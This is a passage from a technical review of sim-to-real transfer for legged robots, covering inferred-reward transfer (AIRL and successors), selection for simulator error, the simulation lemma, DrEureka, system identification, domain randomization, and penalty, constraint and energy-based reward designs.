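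In small random environments with 16 states, a learned reward that could depend only on the state recovered the true reward, and it still led to optimal behaviour after the transition probabilities changed. A reward that could also depend on actions led to behaviour barely better than random after the change.

They then tried two harder tasks. In a maze, the wall moved so that the agent had to go round the other side. Only the version of AIRL with a state-only reward reached the goal consistently. The alternatives encouraged the agent to follow its old route into the wall. In the second, a simulated four-legged "ant" learned to run, and then the experimenters shrank and disabled its two front legs. With the state-only reward, the ant learned to turn round and crawl on its hind legs, scoring 130.3. Training directly on the true reward scored 315.5, and reusing a policy copied from the expert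 scored −58.8.

The inferred reward carried over well enough to produce a new gait, but training on it achieved only about 41% of the score from training on the true reward. Making the reward depend only on states also lowered the score when the environment didn't change. On Half-Cheetah, a simulated running task, the state-only version scored 892, while the unrestricted version scored 1,840.

### Later tests of transfer

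The disabled ant has become a standard test, and later methods have narrowed the gap. *f-IRL* (2020) reports that its method for inferring rewards scored 232.5 on it. Comparing that score with AIRL's 130.3 favors f-IRL, because 232.5 comes from its best run and 130.3 is an average over five. IQ-Learn, by contrast, failed on the transfer task, according to *Maximum-Likelihood Inverse Reinforcement Learning with Finite-Time Guarantees* (2022), which attributes the failure to a reward that can't be separated from the expert's actions and the training dynamics.

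Tests by Zhang and colleagues connect a reward's dependence on the dynamics with its dependence on the algorithm. Several groups had reported that AIRL's rewards transferred poorly, and Zhang and colleagues suspected that the choice of learning algorithm was the cause. They inferred rewards with AIRL using either PPO or SAC, which gives the agent a bonus for keeping its actions unpredictable. Then they trained new agents on those rewards in changed mazes, on the disabled ant, and on an ant with legs twice as long.

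SAC copied the expert better than PPO did in the original environment, but its rewards transferred poorly. Rewards inferred with PPO transferred well, and new agents did best when they used SAC to learn from those rewards, coming close to agents trained on the true reward. The team argues that SAC's entropy bonus leaves a trace in the inferred reward that depends on how the policy behaves in the original environment, and therefore on that environment's dynamics. Their proof assumes that the expert had no such bonus. The experiments, with five runs per condition, give moderate evidence that the algorithm used to infer a reward can affect whether the reward transfers to a new environment.

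Two papers from 2026 suggest that transfer from a single environment is still unreliable. In *ConTraIRL*, Gui, Doshi and Banerjee (2026) consider an agent that has seen a goal and a set of dynamics before, but never together. A reward learned from the original pairings may depend on those pairings. Their method learns separate representations of the goal and the dynamics, then recombines them. It beat earlier methods on four simulated control tasks, but it needs labels for the goal, the dynamics and the stage of the task, along with a few examples of expert behaviour in the new setting.

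Villin, Freihaut and colleagues (2026), in *Inferring Transferable Rewards via Active Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, measured how much a second environment helps in inferring a reward. Earlier theory had shown that watching an expert under as few as two sufficiently different dynamics can be enough to identify the reward. The team generated sets of ten small environments with 20 states each, all with the same true reward, and collected 100 demonstrations in total. They tested the inferred rewards in 1,000 new environments. The table gives the worst shortfall in return, multiplied by 100, so lower is better.

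| Source of the 100 demonstrations | Evenly varied environments | Unevenly varied environments |
|---|---|---|
| One environment, inferring a reward | 18.2 | 24.4 |
| One environment, copying the expert's actions | 15.1 | 20.0 |
| Ten environments in rotation, inferring a reward | 3.2 | 19.6 |
| Ten environments, choosing the most informative | 2.9 | 12.6 |

A reward inferred in one environment did worse in new environments than copying the expert's actions. Spreading the same number of demonstrations over ten evenly varied environments cut the worst shortfall by more than 80%. Spreading them out helped much less when the environments were unevenly varied, because many of the environments gave the same information about the reward.

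These environments are tiny, and the inferred rewards have a simple linear form. For such rewards, Villin and colleagues also prove a bound on the shortfall in any new environment. One part of the bound shrinks as demonstrations accumulate. The other part comes from aspects of the reward that don't affect behaviour in any of the training environments, so more demonstrations there won't reduce it. A designer who keeps tuning a reward in one simulator has the same problem with any term that matters only in other environments.

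## Why do policies trained on simulator-tuned rewards fail elsewhere?

No simulator models a robot's hardware perfectly, so some sim-to-real gap is unsurprising. Training and reward tuning can both widen the gap because they favour behaviour that benefits from the simulator's errors. But some policies fail because the simulator left out something important, such as joint friction. Roboticists haven't settled how much the reward contributes to these failures.

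### Selection for simulator error

Suppose a policy's return in simulation equals its true return plus an error:

$$\hat{J}(\pi) = J(\pi) + e(\pi)$$

A policy is more likely to have the highest simulated return if the simulator overestimates its return by a large amount. The top policy's simulated return is therefore usually too high, even if the simulator's errors average zero over all policies.

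If 1,000 policies are equally good in reality and their simulator scores have independent errors drawn from a standard normal distribution, the highest score will be too high by about 3.2 standard deviations on average. This overestimate averages 1.5 standard deviations with 10 policies and 4.9 with a million.

In practice, policies also differ in true quality. The table shows what happens when a designer picks the best-looking of 1,000 policies with normally distributed true returns and errors. Leads are measured relative to the average policy, in standard deviations of the true return.

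| Spread of errors, relative to true differences | Winner's lead in simulation | Winner's real lead | Part due to error |
|---|---|---|---|
| Half as large | 3.6 | 2.9 | 0.7 |
| Equal | 4.6 | 2.3 | 2.3 |
| Twice as large | 7.2 | 1.4 | 5.8 |

The best of the 1,000 policies has a true lead of 3.2. Choosing by simulated score still beats choosing at random, but as the simulator becomes less accurate, the chosen policy's simulated score rises and its true performance falls.

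These figures are only illustrations, because a learning algorithm makes many small changes to one policy rather than drawing 1,000 unrelated ones, and similar policies have similar errors. But small changes also allow the algorithm to increase an error step by step when this raises the reward. If vibrating the feet slightly moves the simulated robot forward, vibrating them harder may move it further.

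Muratore, Gienger and Peters (2019), in *Assessing Transferability from Simulation to Reality for Reinforcement Learning*, give a general version of the argument. They treat physical parameters such as mass and friction as random, and train a policy to do well on average over n sampled versions of the simulator. They show that

$$\mathbb{E}_{\xi}\Big[\max_{\theta}\hat{J}_n(\theta)\Big] \;\ge\; \max_{\theta}\,\mathbb{E}_{\xi}\big[J(\theta,\xi)\big]$$

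where θ stands for the policy's parameters, ξ for the physical parameters and Ĵₙ for the average return over the n versions. The left side is the return that training appears to achieve. The right side is the best that any single policy can achieve over the whole range of physics. They call the difference the simulation optimization bias, and it can arise even when the errors in the physical parameters average zero.

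A robot that can't tell a slippery floor from a grippy one illustrates the bias. Both floors are equally common.

| Policy | Return on slippery floor | Return on grippy floor | Average |
|---|---|---|---|
| Long strides | 0 | 10 | 5 |
| Short strides | 6 | 6 | 6 |

Training on one randomly chosen floor produces long strides if the floor is grippy, for a return of 10, and short strides if it is slippery, for a return of 6. The average training return is therefore 8, but no policy averages more than 6 across both kinds of floor, so the bias is 2. With two randomly chosen floors, the bias falls to 1, because half the time the pair includes both kinds and long strides no longer look best. Muratore and colleagues prove that the expected bias never grows as n, the number of sampled environments, increases.

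This reasoning assumes that the real world resembles one of the versions the simulator can produce. If the simulator has no joint friction, sampling more versions won't reveal that a policy depends on frictionless joints.

### A second round of selection

Reward tuning adds another round of selection, because the designer usually compares the trained policies in simulation too and keeps the reward whose policy looks best there. Suppose 20 rewards produce policies that are equally good in reality, and the simulator's errors in scoring them are independent and have the same standard deviation. The simulator then overrates the chosen policy by about 1.9 standard deviations relative to a typical one.

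Tuning can also change which terms stay in the reward, and this may matter more than the extra luck. A penalty on torque or abrupt actions often makes the robot slower in simulation. If the penalty helps only on hardware, where motors overheat and joints wear out, the simulated score drops with the lost speed and doesn't include the benefit.

*DrEureka* (Ma, Liang and colleagues, 2024) describes this problem in rewards written by a language model. A robot can often raise its simulated score by over-exerting its motors or moving unnaturally, so a search based on that score tends to favour rewards without safety terms. Without those terms, the next policy trained is freer to use movements that the simulator gets wrong. A designer who watches the videos may notice an odd gait and put the missing safety term back, but a search that receives only a score has no way to detect the gait.

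### How much can a wrong simulator cost?

A standard result called the simulation lemma limits the loss. Wagenmaker, Huang and colleagues (2024), in *Overcoming the Sim-to-Real Gap*, state it for episodes of H steps with a reward between 0 and 1 on each step. The simulator and the real world have the same states, actions, reward and starting state. Their transition probabilities differ by at most ε in total variation, which is the largest disagreement about the probability of any event. Under these conditions,

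$$J_{\text{real}}(\pi^*_{\text{sim}}) \;\ge\; J_{\text{real}}(\pi^*_{\text{real}}) - 2H^2\varepsilon$$

where the two policies are the best one in simulation and the best one in reality.

At each time step, there is a chance of at most ε that simulation and reality diverge, and a divergence changes the return by at most H. Over H steps, any policy's simulated return is therefore within H²ε of its real return. The policy that training selects can fall short of the best real return by up to twice that, 2H²ε, because the simulator may overestimate the selected policy's return and also underestimate the return of the policy that would have been best in reality.

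With ε at 0.001, the guarantee weakens quickly as episodes get longer:

| Steps in an episode | Maximum return | Largest possible loss under the lemma |
|---|---|---|
| 10 | 10 | 0.2 |
| 100 | 100 | 20 |
| 1,000 | 1,000 | 2,000, so no guarantee |

A robot that acts 50 times a second takes 1,000 steps in 20 seconds.

The lemma describes a worst case, and total variation is a strict measure for robots. If a deterministic simulator puts a foot one millimetre from where it really lands, ε is 1, the largest possible value, even though a millimetre may make no difference to walking. So the lemma shows how small errors can add up over an episode, but not which errors would make a robot fall.

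Wagenmaker and colleagues also trained a policy in simulation to push a puck and transferred it directly to a real robot arm, where it failed in all six trials. They then used the simulator to train policies for exploring instead, collected real data with those policies, and learned the task from that data. The resulting policy succeeded in all six trials. The simulator was accurate enough to teach the arm how to reach and move the puck, but not to teach the precise pushes the task needed.

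### The reality gap in evolutionary robotics

Researchers who evolved robot controllers in simulation met the same problem in the 1990s. *Evolving a Behavioral Repertoire for a Walking Robot* (2013) cites Jakobi and colleagues (1995) for its name, the "reality gap". An evolutionary algorithm scores a population of candidates, keeps the best and varies them to produce the next generation, so it directly favors candidates whose scores benefit from simulator error.

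*The Surprising Creativity of Digital Evolution* (2018) describes a simulator that used the Euler method, which treats velocity and acceleration as constant during each time step. The method worked well for typical motion, but creatures evolved that exploited its errors.

A weight on a spring shows where such errors come from. If the simulator uses time steps of a hundredth of a second and the weight takes about six seconds to swing back and forth, the Euler method makes the swing grow by 0.5% every second, which is hard to notice. If the weight swings ten times as fast, the swing grows by 64% every second. The numerical error adds energy to the simulation, so a simulated creature that twitches fast enough can use that energy to move.

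Another simulator saved computation by estimating how large its time steps could be. Creatures evolved bodies of only a few cells, which caused the simulator to take large steps and model their motion poorly. After the researchers patched the exploits in the Euler method case, creatures evolved ways of moving that obeyed the laws of physics, which suggests the main fault was in the simulator rather than the score.

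According to Muratore and colleagues, an early remedy was to keep the simulation minimal and add random noise to the sensors and actuators, so that the learner couldn't rely on small details. Koos, Mouret and Doncieux instead measured the simulator's errors. *Evolving a Behavioral Repertoire for a Walking Robot* explains their transferability approach, in which they test a few controllers on the physical robot and record how much each one's behavior differs from simulation. A regression model then predicts this difference for untested controllers, and the algorithm looks for controllers that perform well in simulation and have a small predicted difference.

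One controller found this way walked 1.19 metres in simulation and 1.09 metres in reality. The method stops rewarding large simulator errors, at least where the regression model can predict them. It reduces the selection problem but doesn't eliminate it, because a controller can still be selected when the regression model underestimates that controller's error.

### DrEureka: changing the reward and keeping the simulator

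Ma and colleagues tested how much the reward matters on a real robot. The robot, a small four-legged Unitree Go1, had to run forward at 2 metres per second along a 5-metre track. GPT-4 wrote candidate rewards as code, and the team trained a policy with each one in simulation and gave GPT-4 the scores as feedback.

They ran this search with and without safety instructions in the prompt. They also tried different settings for domain randomization, which varies the simulator's physical parameters during training. The table gives average results on the real robot.

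| Reward | Domain randomization | Speed (metres per second) | Distance (metres) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Searched for simulated score alone | None | 0.0 | 0.0 |
| Written with safety instructions | None | 1.21 | 4.17 |
| Written with safety instructions | Human-designed | 1.35 | 4.83 |
| Written with safety instructions | By GPT-4, average of 16 settings | 1.66 | 4.64 |
| Written with safety instructions | By GPT-4, best of 16 settings | 1.83 | 5.00 |
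| Human-designed | Human-designed | 1.32 | 4.17 |

The top two rows use the same robot, simulator and learning algorithm, both without randomization. In simulation, the reward without safety instructions produced a speed of 1.83 metres per second, against 1.70 for the reward with them. The search scored each step by exp(−(v − 2)²/0.25), where v is the forward speed, so these speeds score about 0.89 and 0.70. A designer who went by that score would have chosen the reward without safety instructions, which failed.

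In simulation, the policy trained on that reward dragged three of the robot's feet and its hip along the ground. On the real track, the robot fell face-first at the starting line. Changing only the reward, without correcting any of the simulator's errors, produced a policy that ran there at 1.21 metres per second.

The comparison doesn't show which part of the reward made the difference. The reward that failed was

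$$e^{-(v-2)^2/2} \;-\; 0.25\,\lVert a_t - a_{t-1}\rVert \;-\; 0.25\,\lVert\omega\rVert$$

where a is the action and ω is the body's rotation rate. It already penalised abrupt actions and body rotation, so the lesson can't simply be to add a smoothness penalty. The reward that worked multiplied together five terms, for speed, body height, upright posture, joint limits and smooth actions. Because it was a product, a low value for any one term reduced the whole reward. For example, a body 10 cm too low lost 39% of it, and a joint outside its limits lost all of it. Any of these differences could have ruled out the dragging gait.

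The safety instructions also included a person's rough description of what running should look like. They gave a body height of 0.34 metres and said that the torso should stay level and the legs should move smoothly within their limits. The search without safety instructions had no such description.

Each search produced one final reward. The team repeated the training with different random seeds but reports no repeated searches. The result therefore shows that searching for a reward that maximizes simulated score can fail this badly, but it doesn't establish how often this happens.

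The result also doesn't quite show reward function overfitting as Booth and colleagues define it. Their definition compares policies trained in each context, whereas both of these policies trained only in simulation. If the robot had trained on the real floor with the reward that failed, dragging its hip would have earned little, and it might have learned to run. The policy clearly overfitted the simulator, and the reward did not prevent this. No one has tested whether the reward would also lead to the wrong behavior when a policy is trained elsewhere.

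The best configuration ran at 1.83 metres per second and the human design at 1.32, but they differed in both reward and randomization. When both rewards were used with the human randomization, the speeds were 1.35 and 1.32, a negligible difference given how much individual runs varied. So the advantage appeared only with GPT-4's randomization settings. The 1.83 is also the best result from 16 settings tested on the robot, and their average of 1.66 is a fairer figure.

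In simulation, the human-designed reward needed a curriculum that gradually raised the target speed, and training made little progress without it. Although this reward worked on hardware, it depended on the learning context in the way Booth and colleagues warn about.

Bad simulator settings also led to failure with a good reward. The reward had reached 1.21 metres per second with no randomization, but the average speed was 0.09 metres per second when GPT-4 chose the randomization without information about which ranges the policy could cope with. Fifteen of the 16 policies moved in jerky and dangerous ways, often triggering the motors' protective cut-off, and the team scored them as zero.

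### RoboGauge: a second simulator as a check

In *Toward Reliable Sim-to-Real Predictability for MoE-based Robust Quadrupedal Locomotion*, Wu, Guo and colleagues (2026) name "reward overfitting" and the sim-to-real gap as causes of failed transfer. They explain in the introduction that high training rewards don't guarantee stability because policies overfit the simulated robot's dynamics. This is overfitting by the policy, which can happen even when the reward function is well chosen.

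The RoboGauge test suite was used to test policies for the four-legged Unitree Go2 in the simulator MuJoCo after they had been trained in another simulator, Isaac Gym. The tests use slopes, stairs, waves and obstacles at up to ten levels of difficulty, with varying friction. RoboGauge scores how closely the robot follows commands, how hard its motors work and how steadily it moves. A policy that depends on a quirk of Isaac Gym should score lower in MuJoCo, unless MuJoCo has the same quirk.

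To check the predictions, the team used a policy that had done well in training but much worse on the real robot. They recorded the robot running this policy on flat ground and 10 cm stairs with motion-capture cameras, then compared each simulator's scores with the measured ones. All scores run from 0 to 1, and the table gives the average size of the errors.

| Measure | Isaac Gym (training) | MuJoCo (RoboGauge) |
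|---|---|---|
| Following commands | 0.088 | 0.056 |
| Safety of motors and joints | 0.033 | 0.012 |
| Quality of motion | 0.038 | 0.012 |
| Following commands: linear speed only | 0.022 | 0.087 |
| Following commands: turning only | 0.155 | 0.024 |

MuJoCo's predictions were more accurate overall. But Isaac Gym, the training simulator, predicted linear speed about four times as accurately, so its estimate would have been better for a designer who cared only about speed.

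The appendix gives 24 scores, for six measures in each of four movements. Isaac Gym's predictions were too optimistic for 19 of them, including all six on stairs, while MuJoCo's were too optimistic for seven. For turning on stairs, Isaac Gym predicted a score of 0.57 and MuJoCo predicted 0.25, while the real robot scored 0.27.

Selection for simulator error would produce this pattern, since the policy had trained in Isaac Gym and not in MuJoCo. But the team deliberately chose a policy that had looked good in training and then performed poorly on the robot, and any such policy will make the training simulator appear to overestimate performance. A fairer test would compare predictions for policies chosen without regard to their performance on the robot.

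The real-robot trials are a broader check. CTS, HIM and DreamWaQ are earlier training methods that the team ran with the same general set-up.

| Policy | RoboGauge score | Survived sideways pulls of 80–100 newtons | Slippery tile steps completed | Climbed a 30 cm obstacle |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| New method | 0.67 | 18 of 20 | 85 of 85 | 17 of 20 |
| CTS | 0.58 | 11 of 20 | 18 of 85 | 0 of 20 |
| HIM | 0.54 | 8 of 20 | 24 of 85 | 0 of 20 |
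| DreamWaQ | 0.51 | 7 of 20 | 12 of 85 | 0 of 20 |

RoboGauge ranked the four policies in the same order as the pulling test, and its top-scoring policy was the clear winner on every test. During training, by contrast, the new method had not always reached the hardest terrain. Four policies are too few to show how well the score distinguishes policies that perform similarly, and the score ranked CTS and HIM in the opposite order to their results on the stairs.

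None of these trials varied the reward alone. The winning policy had a different network, with specialised parts for different terrains and commands. In the closest thing to a reward experiment, the team relaxed the accuracy required for speed tracking on hard terrain, but they introduced this change together with a training curriculum and reported its effect only in simulation.

Wu and colleagues' reward is also a counterexample to the idea that hand-tuned rewards transfer badly. It is a hand-weighted sum of about 15 terms, mostly of the same kinds that Rudin and colleagues used. Wu and colleagues added a term to stop the thighs spreading outwards and raised the weight on body height when the robot sagged at high speed. The resulting policies worked on snow and sand, and a version with adjusted reward weights ran at 4 metres per second.

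### Friction, motors and delays

Changing the simulated physics can also determine whether a policy transfers. In *Impact of Static Friction on Sim2Real in Robotic Reinforcement Learning*, Hu, Sun and colleagues (2025) trained Saturn Lite, a 32 kg six-legged robot with waterproof joints. Its lower-leg joints have a lot of static friction, the resistance a joint must overcome before it starts to move. The friction was about 1% of the joint's maximum torque, compared with 0.13% for the Go1, and removing the waterproof seals reduced it by 70%.

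The team compared three ways of simulating the joints:

- With standard domain randomization and no static friction, the real robot could walk backwards but fell when it walked forwards.
- With a neural network that had learned from recordings of the real motors, it walked forwards unsteadily and couldn't climb stairs.
- With static friction included in the randomization, it walked steadily and climbed stairs.

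The team mentions no change to the reward between these versions, so the joint model probably caused the difference in results. The paper gives no trial counts, so it is hard to judge how reliable each result is.

Selection for high simulated scores may not have contributed to the failure when the simulator lacked static friction. A policy trained there can fail because it never learned to push hard enough to overcome the friction, even if it found no exploit. Any policy trained in that simulator might have had the same trouble, including one with a mediocre score.

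Hu and colleagues also tested the policies in another simulator, Webots. The version without static friction did best there and worst on the real robot. This is a serious problem for methods such as RoboGauge, since two simulators can agree only because they leave out the same thing.

*Dynamics Randomization Revisited* (Xie, Da and colleagues, 2020) describes trotting and pacing policies that were trained in simulation with a simple hand-designed reward and no domain randomization, and that worked on a real four-legged Laikago robot without further training. The reward measured how closely the robot's joints, position and orientation matched a rough sketch of the desired gait, and had no separate penalty for torque or jerky actions. The trotting robot carried an extra 10 kg, about as much as in simulation, but it could climb slopes of only 4 degrees, compared with 11 in simulation.

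When the team then made the motors hold their target positions four times as stiffly, policies failed on the robot. They also failed when the team gave the policy no information about the body's velocity. Adding domain randomization fixed neither problem. With stiff motors, the robot sometimes kicked a foot backwards because the foot hadn't yet reached the ground when the motion required it to. With softer motors, the joints could yield when a foot landed early or late.

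These results suggest that control design can matter more than the reward or the randomization. But a reward for following a reference gait leaves a policy little room to discover strange movements that selection could act on. The team also smoothed the real robot's motor commands with a filter, which had some of the effect of a smoothness penalty.

Learned motor models are more evidence that dynamics matter. Hwangbo and colleagues introduced them for a four-legged robot, according to *Sim-to-Real Transfer for Muscle-Actuated Robots via Generalized Actuator Networks* (2026). A network learned to predict the torque the real joints produced, and policies trained with it could walk and recover from falls on the real robot without further training. Several later projects on legged robots used the same approach.

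Fey, Margolis and colleagues (2025), in *Bridging the Sim-to-Real Gap for Athletic Loco-Manipulation*, use a learned motor model to reduce what they call reward hacking. They wanted a robot to throw a ball as far as possible or lift a weight quickly. Rewards for such goals allow more athletic movement than rewards for following a reference, but they are easier to exploit. If a simulated motor delivers more torque than the real one can, and the robot uses the extra torque to throw further, the result is both reward hacking and a modelling error.

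### Separating the two explanations

A policy can exploit a simulator only if the simulator has an error and exploiting it earns a high reward, so correcting either the simulator or the reward can prevent the failure. The Go1's dragging gait would have worked if the real ground had behaved like the simulated ground. A reward that kept the body up and level avoided that gait without any change to the simulator. Saturn Lite had a different kind of problem, because the simulator lacked the joint friction that the real robot had to cope with under any reward.

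A policy can also work on a real robot despite a large error in the simulator. Ma and colleagues used randomization and a learned motor model to train the Go1 to balance on a yoga ball. Their simulator treated the ball as rigid, although the real one was soft and bouncy. The robot stayed on for an average of 10.7 seconds in simulation and 15.4 seconds in the laboratory. The comparison favours the real robot, because a strap kept it near the centre of the room and only the simulated trials included disturbances.

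An experiment that separated the explanations would cross several rewards with several simulator settings and test every combination on hardware. The DrEureka results supply three of the four cells in the smallest version of that experiment:

| Reward | No randomization | Randomization by GPT-4 (average) |
|---|---|---|
| Searched for simulated score alone | 0.0 metres per second | Not reported |
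| Written with safety instructions | 1.21 metres per second | 1.66 metres per second |

If the top-row reward produced a good run once training included randomization, better treatment of the physics would have been enough to fix the dragging gait. If the robot still fell, the reward would also have needed to change.

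## Which changes to training help a policy transfer?

After a failed transfer, a designer can change the simulator's physics, the reward, or how much of the learning happens on the real robot. Each kind of change has produced policies that work on hardware. Some changes stop an exploit from increasing the policy's reward, while others replace one set of hand-chosen numbers with another, such as 15 reward weights with 15 friction ranges, which helps the designer little.

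### Fitting the simulator to the robot

System identification means measuring how a robot moves and adjusting the simulator until the simulated robot moves the same way. In *Towards bridging the gap*, Bjelonic, Tischhauser and Hutter (2025) hold a robot's body fixed in the air and swing its legs at a rising frequency for about 20 seconds. They then replay the same commands in 4,096 copies of the simulator, each with different parameter values, and use an evolutionary search to look for the values that best reproduce the recorded joint angles. A robot with 12 joints has 49 values to fit: inertia, damping, friction and an angle offset for each joint, plus one delay for the whole robot. The search takes 10 to 24 hours on one graphics card.

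On ANYmal, the team compared three policies trained in different simulators with the same reward and no randomized dynamics. The policy trained without a model of the joints lost its gait within about three seconds, and a crane had to catch the robot. The policies trained with the fitted model and with a learned motor model both walked at about 0.85 metres per second when told to walk at 1, so with this reward, transfer depended on the simulator.

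Miller, Yu and colleagues (2025), in *High-Performance Reinforcement Learning on Spot*, fitted eight simulator values for joint friction and motor limits to recordings of Boston Dynamics' four-legged robot Spot running. Small errors build up over a run, so even a nearly correct simulation soon drifts from the recording. The team therefore compared the overall distributions of joint angles, joint speeds and actions. Spot's top sustained speed rose from 3.7 to 5.2 metres per second, compared with 1.6 for the manufacturer's own controller.

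Identification does remove exploits. For example, a gait that relies on frictionless joints stops earning reward once the simulated joints have friction. But identification corrects only the quantities that someone thought to include. ANYmal ran at about 4 metres per second in the fitted simulator and only about 3 in reality, because the simulator had no limit on battery current. The reward may also need retuning. Miller and colleagues adjusted some of their reward weights after refitting the simulator, so the better physics may not account for all of Spot's extra speed.

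### Training on a range of simulators

Domain randomization varies the simulator's parameters during training, so the designer doesn't have to find the one correct simulator. In *Sim-to-Real*, Tan, Zhang and colleagues (2018) trained Minitaur, a small four-legged robot, with new, randomly chosen physical parameters in every episode. Its mass ranged from 80% to 120% of the measured value, its inertia from 50% to 150%, and its control delay from 0 to 40 milliseconds. An exploit that works at only one setting earns little reward on average across these ranges.

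Each version of the training produced 100 controllers, and the three with the best simulated returns were each run three times on the real robot. This is a hard test, because picking the best of 100 by simulated return favours controllers that benefit from simulator error. With randomization and only four sensor inputs, the robot trotted more than three metres without falling in all nine runs.

Randomization didn't make up for a poor simulator, though. Random pushes during training had much the same effect as random physics, but controllers trained with pushes in the original simulator still performed badly on the robot. Tan and colleagues also had to model the motors and the delay accurately.

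Randomization makes policies more cautious, which can lower their returns. Across a range of simulated test conditions, the randomized controllers' returns varied less but were lower on average. In the previous section's example, a robot can't tell slippery floors from grippy ones. Short strides earn 6 on either floor, while long strides earn 10 on a grippy floor and nothing on a slippery one. If both floors are equally common in training, the robot does best with short strides. If it will only ever walk on grippy floors, it then earns 4 points less than it would with long strides. Long strides become the better choice in training only when more than 60% of the floors are grippy.

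Some methods go further and optimise for the worst conditions in the range. They would produce a policy that takes short strides even if 90% of the floors were grippy. In their survey *What Transfers in Robot Learning?*, He and Xu (2026) conclude that this caution helps when the target conditions are unknown and failure has serious consequences, but otherwise sacrifices performance needlessly.

Designers can limit the loss by identifying the robot's parameters first and then randomizing over a narrower range, as *Sim-to-Real Transfer in Deep Reinforcement Learning for Bipedal Locomotion* (2025) recommends. They can also train the robot to estimate its conditions as it walks, as *RMA* does. A robot that could recognise the floor would take long strides on one and short strides on the other, for an average of 8, but it would still have to train on both floors.

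According to He and Xu, designers still choose the ranges largely by experience, so much of the tuning has only shifted from reward weights to training conditions. *HuMBLE* (2026), a method for training humanoids from recordings of human motion, is a typical case. When the team first ran the final policy on a real Unitree G1, its ankles were too stiff. They added rough ground to the training, but only from the halfway point, so that it wouldn't spoil the human-like style that the policy learned first. Designers tune reward weights in the same way, by watching what the policy does and adjusting.

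### Penalties on torque and jerk

A penalty on torque or abrupt actions reduces the reward a policy can gain by exploiting the simulator's errors, though the errors remain. *Adversarial Motion Priors Make Good Substitutes for Complex Reward Functions* (Escontrela, Peng and colleagues, 2022) shows what can happen without one. A simulated Unitree A1 trained only to match commanded speeds moved by vibrating its feet violently against the ground. It averaged 0.42 metres per second when commanded to move at 0.4, so a designer looking only at speed would have seen nothing wrong. But it used nine times as much energy per metre as a policy trained with 13 additional hand-written terms, most of them penalties.

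Penalties are popular, but there is little hardware evidence that they help a policy transfer. Spot's reward penalised torque, joint acceleration and changes in action, and the robot ran at 5.2 metres per second, but Miller and colleagues report no version without these penalties. Escontrela and colleagues considered their vibrating policy too violent to run on a real robot, and few teams will risk a robot to test a policy trained without penalties. Ma and colleagues did run a policy trained with a bad reward on a real Go1, but that reward already penalised abrupt actions, so a smoothness term doesn't guarantee transfer.

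Penalties also require the most tuning of any remedy here, because each one has its own weight to balance against speed.

### Limits in place of prices

If tilting the body makes a robot faster, a policy trained with a fixed penalty on tilt will still tilt as long as the extra speed adds more reward than the penalty subtracts. With a constraint, the designer sets a limit on the tilt directly instead of choosing the size of a penalty.

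ROGER, the method that Srisuchinnawong and Manoonpong propose, turns limits into weights that change during training. For a single penalty of size p with limit L, the reward is

$$r = \big(1 - \Delta\big)\,r_{\text{speed}} - \Delta\,p, \qquad \Delta = \min\big\{(p/L)^2,\; 1\big\}$$

The p in Δ is an estimate from recent episodes with a safety margin of three standard deviations, so the weights start to shift before the robot reaches the limit. With several penalties, the squared ratios are added together, and each penalty's share of the weight is proportional to its squared ratio. For a tilt limit of 0.2 radians (about 11 degrees), the weights are as follows.

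| Estimated tilt (radians) | Weight on speed | Weight on tilt penalty |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1 | 0 |
| 0.05 | 0.94 | 0.06 |
| 0.10 | 0.75 | 0.25 |
| 0.20 or more | 0 | 1 |

At the tilt limit, speed has no weight in the reward, so moving faster cannot offset more tilt. When the robot is level, the tilt penalty has no weight and does not slow it down.

Srisuchinnawong and Manoonpong first compared methods on a simulated Unitree B1, a 60 kg four-legged robot, after tuning each method. A well-chosen fixed penalty kept the robot within its limits except for three violations in 25,000 steps, but the robot reached only about 0.3 metres per second. With ROGER, it reached 0.6 metres per second, with one violation in 50,000 steps. A robot rewarded for speed alone was no faster than with ROGER, and it tilted by more than 30 degrees.

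They then trained the real B1 to walk from scratch, without a simulator. In five trials of almost an hour each, it never fell, and it was walking at 0.3 metres per second after about 40 minutes. Slack ropes on a wheeled frame were there to catch it. The robot took short steps and barely lifted its feet, which helped it stay within the tilt limits while it was still trying out random movements. They didn't run a fixed-penalty version on the real robot, so they compared the two methods only in simulation.

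A policy that learns on hardware can't exploit simulator errors, but learning on hardware was practical here partly because the controller produces rhythmic leg movements by design and the team locked the joints that swing the legs sideways. ROGER didn't reliably prevent falls when they used it with PPO and an ordinary neural network on a simulated one-legged hopper.

A tilt limit in degrees is easier to choose than a weight, because a designer can work it out from the robot's hardware. But Bjelonic and colleagues point out that constraints shift part of the tuning to choosing and scaling the limits. The designer also has to think of the right quantity to limit, since a robot that vibrates its feet while keeping its body level would satisfy both of ROGER's tilt limits.

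### One energy term instead of many penalties

Vibrating, stamping and straining against a joint all waste energy, so a single penalty on energy use might replace most of the others. Fu, Kumar and colleagues (2021), in *Minimizing Energy Consumption Leads to the Emergence of Gaits in Legged Robots*, tested this on a Unitree A1. (This is a different team from the one behind AIRL.) Their reward for walking straight ahead at a target speed v* is

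$$r = -20\,|v_x - v^*| - v_y^2 - \omega^2 - 0.04\,\tau\cdot\dot q + 20\,v^*$$

where v_x and v_y are the forward and sideways speeds, ω is the turning rate, τ stands for the joint torques and q̇ for the joint speeds. The product τ·q̇ is mechanical power. The last term is a survival bonus, and its size matters. With a target of 0.9 metres per second, a robot that stands still loses 18 for being too slow and gets 18 for staying up, for a total of zero. Walking at the target speed earns 18 minus the cost of the energy. The bonus therefore grows with the target speed without ever making it profitable to stand still. In training, the robot did learn to stand first and only later began to walk.

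The same weights produced a walk at a target of 0.375 metres per second, a trot at 0.9 and a bounding gait at 1.5. The real robot averaged 0.396, 0.914 and 1.714 metres per second over three trials at each target. Torque, foot slip and changes in torque all fell during training, although the reward didn't include them. Without the energy term, the simulated robot tapped its feet rapidly, and Fu and colleagues judged that this would burn out real motors. They measured energy use only in simulation.

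The shorter reward works only alongside many other design choices. On flat simulated ground, all ten training runs ended in unnatural, unstable gaits, so the team trained on bumpy terrain. A single policy trained at all speeds learned to walk and trot but never to bound. To get all three gaits from one policy, the team trained a specialist for each speed, then trained a fourth policy to imitate the specialists. They also randomized friction, payload and motor strength, and relied on *RMA* to adapt to the real robot. The energy term removes the rapid-tapping exploit, but some of the tuning now goes into the terrain and the order of training.

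Bjelonic and colleagues use only four kinds of reward term: speed tracking, energy, collisions and the speed at which feet hit the ground. They say the fitted simulator makes this possible. The same weight on the energy term worked for two robots of just over 50 kg, but a 4 kg robot needed one eight times larger. On a 400-metre running track, ANYmal used 32% less energy per metre, relative to its body weight, than in the group's earlier tests. This figure is hard to interpret because the earlier tests used an older version of the robot on a warmer day.

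### Measuring the reward on the robot

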